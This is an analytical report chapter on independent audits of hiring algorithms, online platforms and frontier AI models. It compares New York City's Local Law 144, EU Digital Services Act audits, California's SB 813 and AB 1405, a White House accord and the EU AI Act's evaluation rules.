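New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but enforcement began in July. The audit firm Holistic AI attributes the delay to concerns at a public hearing about who would count as an independent auditor and whether the city had chosen a suitable statistic.

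The final rule disqualifies anyone "involved in using, developing, or distributing" the tool from auditing it, according to *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023). It also disqualifies anyone who has an employment relationship with an employer that wants to use the tool, or a financial interest in that employer or the vendor. The audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest.

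This definition is much shorter than the accountants' code. The New York rule covers employment during the audit, so someone who left the employer a week before it began might qualify if they had never worked on the tool. Auditors also don't need a licence.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each category of race, ethnicity and sex. This is the ratio behind the four-fifths rule that HireVue applied, with each category's selection rate divided by the highest one, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). If the tool gives scores and doesn't select anyone, the auditor uses the share of each category that scored above the median. The auditor must also combine the categories, because a tool can treat women and Black applicants tolerably well on average and still do badly by Black women. In this invented example, 800 people apply:

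| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 88 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 200 | 88 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.76 |

Counted by sex alone, 47% of men and 41% of women get through, a ratio of 0.87. Counting by race alone gives the same ratio. Both are above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb. Black women fall below it, but this shows only when sex and race are counted together.

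Local Law 144 does not require an impact ratio of at least 0.8. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.76, or even 0.30, has met its duty to audit and publish, though other discrimination laws still apply to its hiring.

Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, according to Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144* (2023). This is statistically reasonable because a ratio based on a handful of people varies a lot from year to year. With 10,000 applicants, though, an auditor could omit a group of 199. The auditor must also report the number of people excluded from the calculation because their race or sex was unknown.

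New York City's law sets no level of assurance. It doesn't require the auditor to give an opinion, and it doesn't specify how thoroughly the auditor must check the employer's data. The closest accounting equivalent is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which a practitioner carries out listed steps and reports the results without giving any assurance. One auditor might trace a sample of applicants back to the original records, while another might only calculate the ratios from a spreadsheet the employer supplied. Both could call the result an independent bias audit, and the table of ratios would look the same to a job applicant.

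### The "null compliance" study

Five months after enforcement began, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported on a search of 391 employers for published audits and notices to candidates. The search was done by 155 Cornell University students, who looked as a job seeker might and spent up to half an hour on each employer. After verification, the researchers counted 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

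The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring algorithm, or may use one without having heard of the law. It may have decided that its tool is out of scope, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it keeps private. The students could also have missed a notice that the employer sends by email, or a report on an obscure page. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

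Employers have a lot of say in whether the city's law covers them. It applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer at the start that its tool wasn't covered.

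The published results may not be representative. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market scored below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

An employer's lawyer might well recommend withholding a bad audit result. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A published ratio of 0.7 could be evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, and the auditors' account is second-hand. But one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, and the lack of low ratios would be hard to explain unless employers were withholding some of them.

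The sample was not representative because it came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates. Wright and colleagues also credit the law with making employers measure their tools, discuss them internally and consider whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. The formula is cheap to apply, and researchers can compare the reports. A grade of assurance would have made the 18 published reports easier to judge, but it would not have affected the reports that employers did not publish.

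### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an assessment of DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance.

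In a review of 32 companies, DCWP had found one instance of non-compliance, whereas the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's count is uncertain because the staff faced some of the same ambiguity in the law as the Cornell students. But the gap is too wide to blame entirely on the law's wording, and the Comptroller's more careful review found a good deal that DCWP had missed.

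DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An enforcer most needs to find these employers, but a system that depends on complaints can't do this well, since applicants rarely know that software has screened them.

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and it now has more money and staff. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes tougher enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The alert covers the department's work generally, including pricing and subscriptions, so it is only modest evidence that bias audits will improve.

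New York City's law requires employers to measure a disparity but sets no limit on it. In Illinois, by contrast, using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The Illinois amendments also require employers to tell employees when they use AI.

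### How the EU set a grade

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each one to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors must check compliance with dozens of duties, from publishing clear terms of service to reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children.

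The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires reasonable assurance, the same level as a financial audit, which it defines as "high but not absolute". Platforms cannot buy a cheaper review with a lower level of assurance. Auditors must analyse the same inherent, control and detection risks that accountants do, justify their sample sizes, and attach their contract with the platform to the report.

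For each duty, the auditor rates the platform's compliance as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means that the platform has complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the platform's benchmarks. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which must be negative if the conclusion on even one duty is negative. This makes the headline result nearly useless for comparing platforms. Suppose a platform has a 94% chance of avoiding a negative conclusion on each of 40 duties, and treat the duties as independent. Its chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion is then

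0.94⁴⁰ ≈ 8%

So a platform with a fairly good record would fail overall about 92% of the time. Actual results are similar. In the 2025 round, auditors gave negative overall opinions to 19 of 23 services, even though only 6% of their conclusions on individual duties were negative, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG performs some of these audits.

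### Who may audit a platform

The EU's independence rules go much further than New York's. Under Article 37, an auditor must not have provided the platform with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. An auditor cannot audit the same platform under these rules for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

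The Commission interprets "other services" broadly, to include consultancy, staff training, building software and moderating content. Even a one-off test of a platform's moderation system for internal purposes would count. The platform, as the client, has to check an auditor's independence before hiring it, but the auditor's report must include supporting documents so that others can check too.

The DSA's rules do not exclude firms that audit the same company's accounts. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, in 2024. Many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. The rules may have stopped firms from advising a platform on DSA compliance and then auditing the result, but they did not bring in many new kinds of auditor. The ten-year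 limit will not force any auditor out until about 2034.

### Auditing without workable criteria

Audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) took their methods as well as their assurance level from accounting. According to KPMG, 17 of the first 19 reports used ISAE 3000, an assurance standard written for accountants. The standard requires suitable criteria, but hardly any existed for some DSA duties.

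Under the delegated regulation, auditors should base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform already uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose a platform aims to review reports of self-harm videos within 72 hours and meets that target. An auditor who considers 72 hours far too slow can say so in a remark, but if the auditor still deems the platform compliant by its own benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Accountants, by contrast, cannot presume that a company's own criteria are suitable.

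The Commission's regulation also requires auditors to make harder judgments. They must examine whether a platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". They are supposed to compare risks before and after each countermeasure, but nobody has defined how large a reduction in risk is enough.

KPMG's figures for 2025 suggest how much this matters. The table compares a fairly concrete duty with two open-ended ones.

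| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to contest the decision | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

A late notice is much easier to prove than an inadequate assessment of risks to public debate, so the audit results probably don't show that platforms are worse at sending notices than at managing risks to society. KPMG links the many comments on the risk duties to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of those duties. On the narrow duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, 87% of conclusions were positive.

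In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked only procedure on systemic risks. They looked at whether a platform had a documented process and whether it linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, a platform must assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact". Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but none said that a particular launch had needed an assessment, because that would have meant deciding what "critical" means.

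Auditors also interpret the same duty differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a rule about labelling commercial content. Auditors found all eight compliant, despite apparent inconsistencies in how they understood the rule and how rigorously they tested it. Reasonable assurance should mean much the same thing in each report, but it can't if auditors interpret the rule differently.

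Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Auditors gave no negative conclusions on these duties in 2025, compared with between 13% and 25% a year earlier, depending on the duty. KPMG still found that many platforms said too little about how they weight different factors. A positive conclusion means only that the platform disclosed enough and offered the option. The risk that a recommender algorithm pushes teenagers towards harmful videos falls under systemic risk, where the criteria are weakest.

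Better audit criteria may help. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). In the 2026 round, which was still incomplete at the start of December, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. It rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would threaten adults' privacy and push users to less safe sites. FTI had reached the same conclusion the year before, so the guidelines can't fully explain the rating, and the earlier negative audit had not persuaded Pornhub to change its position.

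### X's change of auditor

In the first round, FTI audited X and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and content moderation affected these risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never gave FTI that assessment.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. The company pointed out that the Commission was already investigating it and might interpret the law differently from FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports by late 2025, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, according to Albert.

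An industry group that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG advises that auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform's compliance with it. BDO did this in its audit of X. In the first round of audits, auditors had withheld conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for the same reason.

The auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. The argument has some basis, because accountants do disclaim a conclusion when they lack evidence that could change it. But the Commission might hold unseen evidence about any platform, and FTI still reached conclusions about X. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Whatever the reason, readers get no independent opinion in the cases that worried the Commission enough to investigate.

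A fixed grade makes this worse in one respect, because an auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance can't offer a lower grade and so gives no conclusion. Accountants have good reasons for not letting a client downgrade to a review when there isn't enough evidence. But an auditor could still publish a detailed account of what it tested and found, without giving a conclusion, and leave the Commission to decide.

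X did nothing that the independence rules prohibit. The rules ban contingent fees, so a platform cannot pay more for a good result, but it can hire a different auditor after a bad one. Some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically, so a ban on switching would be a poor remedy. A more modest remedy would be to require the platform to explain the change publicly and the departing auditor to give a statement.

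The withheld conclusions also make the published results harder to compare. KPMG counted no negative conclusions on individual duties for X in 2025, yet X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. Auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram for the same reason. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of them in 2025, while Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service with a fully positive opinion. The results for Wikipedia and Stripchat are partly an artefact of how KPMG counted conclusions, because their auditors gave one conclusion per article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article.

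### What the European audits have achieved

In its explanation of the rules, the European Commission argued that publishing the audits would bring a "step-change" in transparency and give the public a basis for comparison. The prediction about transparency has largely come true. Anyone can now read hundreds of pages about how each platform handles complaints, advertising and children's accounts, and learn which auditor checked what.

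Platforms also appear to be fixing some of the problems. According to KPMG, negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Platforms have probably improved on concrete duties such as maintaining a public archive of advertisements. Whether they improved overall is less clear, because four services were new in 2025, one demanding auditor had lost a client, and the percentages exclude cases where the auditor reached no conclusion.

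Progress on systemic risk is more doubtful. *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'*, written by Arning for the campaign group Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compares the platforms' second set of published risk reports with earlier ones and finds no relevant progress. KPMG looked at audit conclusions and thought the platforms' risk frameworks had matured. Both could be right, since a company can improve its procedures for assessing risk without learning or disclosing much more about the risks.

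Legally required audits have done better at keeping a company's own account separate from the auditor's. Google (2025) published management's report on Google Play's compliance in the same document as the "Assurance Report of Independent Accountants", but under a separate heading. In the audit report that X (2025) published, the auditor states that it did not examine X's separate report on how X was responding to recommendations. A hurried reader might still miss the distinction, but it is clearer than anything HireVue's customers had in 2021.

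The same rules will soon apply to OpenAI, a frontier developer. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine because it can search the web in response to users' prompts, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties. The delegated regulation then gives the auditor up to a year to finish the first report, so it should arrive by about January 2028.

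That audit will cover ChatGPT's duties as an online service in the EU, including its risks to minors and elections, but not OpenAI's models in general, which fall under the separate EU AI Act. The Commission's delegated regulation already requires auditors to assess a platform's controls on language models before deciding how to test them. The Commission has begun evaluating the whole DSA and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). Unless it publishes more specific criteria before then, ChatGPT's first auditor will have to start from the benchmarks OpenAI supplies.

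## Rules on outside assessment of frontier AI: California, the White House and the EU

New York City requires outside audits of hiring software, and the EU requires them of large online platforms, but lawmakers have been more hesitant to require them of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Legislators in both California and New York State put an annual audit requirement in a frontier AI bill, then removed it. Most of the rules from 2025 and 2026 apply to companies that choose to bring in an outside assessor, or to the assessors themselves.

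### California's independent verification organisations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It creates an official title, independent verification organisation (IVO), for AI auditors that the state considers expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, designates IVOs.

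The agency must publish its application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and supply documents that let the agency check their claims. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

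Independence here means that an IVO does not depend on the assessed company for its operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. An IVO may take payment from that company at "reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the result.

The law sets no date for the first designation. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed, the first IVOs will appear in 2028 at the earliest. Each must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report, starting at least 12 months after designation, so the first reports would arrive in 2029 or later. An IVO must summarise its standards and methods and describe any changes to its application, governance or funding that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the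 unredacted text for five years.

An IVO does not have to report what it found in any audit. The annual reports should help a customer judge the IVO, but they need not reveal anything about a particular developer.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. These must cover failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Cybersecurity matters because an auditor with deep access may hold the developer's secrets, which a thief could then steal from the auditor instead.

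SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or releasing an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

Earlier drafts of the bill gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. By March 2025, McNerney's bill called for the state's Attorney General to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), which would certify AI models and applications as safe enough, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

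Under the March 2025 draft, a developer sued over an injury would have had an affirmative defence if its certificate was valid when the injury occurred. It would have escaped liability by proving that it held the certificate, unless the claim was one of intentional misconduct. For example, if the developer's filter for hazardous requests failed and a user obtained instructions for making a poison, the certificate would have protected the developer against an injured person's claim of carelessness.

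A later draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption. The court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, for instance with emails showing that staff knew about the flaw and did nothing.

The bill had also dropped the presumption by January 2026. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the 5 January version, which proposed a state commission and renamed the private assessors IVOs. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The developer can present the audit in court, and the injured person can argue that the auditor barely looked at the filter.

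The affirmative defence deserved to be removed. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a hearing analysis, staff warned that immunity discourages companies from being careful and leaves injured people to bear the losses. They also reported that Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as MROs. Fathom was therefore backing a law that might have let companies use its own certificates to defeat lawsuits. Each MRO would also have audited its own independence from the AI industry.

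Such a certificate would have given a developer the same benefit no matter how thorough the certifier was, so developers would have had a strong reason to choose a lenient one. The enacted law instead gives developers little reason to pay for an audit, especially one that might find something a plaintiff could use.

The final wording on lawsuits is also looser than that of a July 2026 version, which referred to an audit performed "on the system or model" according to a published standard. The enacted text omits that phrase and refers to a standard "identified" under the law. Read literally, it covers an audit of some other system by an auditor who is not an IVO. A judge would presumably give such an audit little weight, but the text doesn't say so.

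It is also unclear which standards will count as "identified", because the state will no longer write any. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from 1 July, the bill at that stage would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would have tested whether an AI system met state law, and an advanced safety standard, applied by IVOs, would have tested whether the system substantially exceeded the minimum.

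The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, feared conflicts with similar schemes in other states, including a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Legislators removed the commission and both tiers. Instead, the agency must convene working groups to help it identify standards, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

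The two tiers would have shown how good an AI system was but not how much checking an auditor had done, so they were no substitute for levels of assurance. They would, however, have supplied the official criteria that AI auditors mostly lack. The Chamber was probably right about the seven people, although the state could have answered that objection by hiring more experts.

As late as the summer of 2026, a draft defined an IVO as an auditor with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The enacted text drops "financial" and allows market-rate fees.

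A strict reading of the earlier wording might have excluded every auditor paid by its client, which is nearly all auditors. Without the change, the scheme may have had no members. The new wording also means that an IVO could earn 80% of its income from one developer, at ordinary rates. However, the law requires the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement, so the criteria due by 2028 could include a cap on income from a single client, as the AI Assurance Levels do from AAL-2 upwards.

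### A register of AI auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813, and it will probably affect more auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

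To register, an auditor only has to supply contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies. The agency does not have to test the auditor's competence. But members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem. The agency can also refer a case to the Attorney General. Until now, AI auditors have rarely had anything to lose by breaking the rules.

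AB 1405 is more specific about independence than SB 813:

- An auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such a tie by itself.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the thing under audit.
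- Individuals may not seek or negotiate a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of finishing its audit. The enacted rule applies only during the audit, so an auditor can start job talks with the client the day after the audit ends. An auditor who hopes for such a job still has a reason to be lenient during the audit.

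The auditor's report must set out the audit's scope, its results and the basis for them, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. The auditor gives the report to the client, which does not have to publish it, so AB 1405 would not have stopped HireVue from leaving ORCAA's caveats out of its press release.

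The law does not require auditors to state a level of assurance. As with New York City's bias audits, an auditor could sign the same statement after a quick look or after months of testing. Licensed accountants are a partial exception. Under AB 1405, they count as meeting the rules on reports and independence if they follow their own professional standards, which distinguish between kinds of engagement. From 2029, the register may therefore list some auditors who state a level of assurance and others who don't.

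It is unclear how much frontier AI work AB 1405 will cover. California already requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so an audit of whether a developer followed its framework looks like a covered audit. METR's October review of Anthropic might not be one, because METR was judging whether the risk of catastrophe was low, and state law sets no maximum for that risk. The register may therefore leave out the assessments that matter most to people worried about catastrophe.

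### The White House accord

Twenty days after the California signings, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order of the same day, which told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". Executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

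The accord describes four layers of checks. First, each company pledges to run internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unauthorised access to computer systems. Second, it pledges to assign an internal team to make sure those controls work. Third, the company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers.

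The accord is voluntary. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a light approach, opposite to the government's June plan to examine frontier models before release.

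"Operating as intended" is a narrow test. If a developer intends its filter to stop 95% of hazardous requests and it does, an assessor could truthfully report that the filter is operating as intended, even if 95% is far too low. Auditors of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act face the same problem when they measure a platform against its own benchmarks, but they can add a remark that the public will read.

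The accord also does not define who may carry out assessments. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece for Fortune, Avani Desai objects that it leaves out assessors' qualifications, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from some of the remedies she suggests, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation where appropriate.

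She is still right about the text. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. A developer could keep the promise by giving a large team six months of access to its systems. It could also, arguably, hire a small consultancy to spend a week on controls the consultancy had helped design, one of Desai's examples. The accord's only safeguard is the word "independent", whereas California will prohibit the second arrangement for covered audits from 2029.

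In June 2026, Anthropic, one of the signatories, had published a much more precise framework for legislation that would require developers to engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. Under the terms quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the report's main claims and whether the redactions were appropriate. Apart from protecting confidential information, the evaluator would generally be free to publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct. The accord that Anthropic's chief executive signed three months later includes none of these provisions.

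According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord promises that its steps will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But it names company directors as the recipients of the assessor's reports. Customers may learn only that an assessment took place, probably from the company.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists dates that administration officials and the companies agreed on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

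This sequence is awkward because a company could hire its auditor a month before it finishes writing the standards its controls must meet. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices. Until they produce some, the six auditors may each be measuring something different.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU has gone into more detail about outside evaluation of frontier models. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from a model's most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

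The Act does not specify how to do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign it but later signed the White House accord.

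Under the Code, a signatory assesses a model for several systemic risks, including help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. For each risk, qualified independent outsiders should evaluate the model in addition to the developer's own staff, subject to two exceptions.

The first applies when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one with respect to that risk. A developer therefore does not have to commission a new evaluation for every small update. But the developer makes the comparison itself and may miss a change that an outsider would have caught.

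A developer can also do without outside evaluators if it has searched for qualified ones and failed to appoint any. It must start looking early, and the Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could be broad, because frontier AI has few independent evaluators.

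To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. These conditions protect the quality of the work or the developer's information. None of them resembles AB 1405's rules on recent employment or on auditing one's own work, so here too, protection against conflicts of interest depends largely on how "independent" is interpreted.

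The Code is stronger on the conditions of testing. Developers must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, though it was not that model's only outside tester. A developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of evaluators' tests without their permission. A developer that kept the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

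The developer describes the evaluations in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The developer must attach or link to any reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must show which exception applied. The AI Office can therefore compare the evaluators' reports with the developer's account of them.

The public sees less, because a signatory publishes a summary of its report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary can leave out sensitive commercial information. Under the Code, neither the developer nor the evaluator has to state a level of assurance.

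### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act has different rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does the whole assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, and puts the CE mark on the product. Once these duties apply, a company like HireVue could sell its hiring software across the EU without any outsider having examined it. In New York City, the same software would need an independent bias audit every year.

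Some systems need an outside assessor. A provider of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the relevant official technical standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU member state has authorised to do such assessments. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

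This division makes sense because thousands of companies, many of them small, may sell high-risk systems, and there are far too few notified bodies to examine them all. Product safety law has also relied on manufacturers' own declarations for decades, with regulators checking afterwards. But manufacturers of toys and machinery had detailed technical standards to test against, and AI developers have far fewer.

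A CE mark shows something about how the system was checked. If a notified body took part in the conformity assessment, its identification number appears next to the mark. A mark without a number means the provider did the assessment itself. This is a rough grade, and it is compulsory, unlike the grade on a system card, but very few shoppers or job applicants would know to look for it.

### Disclosure in place of audits

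An earlier version of SB 53, California's main frontier AI law, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols, with the results going to the Attorney General. Legislators removed this requirement before Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that legislators had also removed audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care, and reported in July 2026 that no bill requiring independent AI audits had yet become law in California.

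A likely reason appears in the committee's analysis, which quotes business groups that opposed an early version of AB 1405. They described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors' conduct. Committee staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and how, more than a lack of interest in audits.

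One objection to compulsory audits is that there are too few AI auditors, but few people will train as auditors while nobody has to hire one. SB 813 and AB 1405 are an attempt to build the profession first. If it works, that objection will be weaker when a legislator next proposes a compulsory audit.

SB 53 does require a large frontier developer, when it releases a new frontier model, to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none therefore has to disclose that. This requirement is the closest frontier AI law has come to the accountants' notice that "no assurance is provided", although a developer that did use outside evaluators can describe their work in its own words.

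SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers also may not mislead people about how they follow their safety frameworks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Like the FTC's powers, the ban would be easier to use against an invented evaluation than against a selective quotation.

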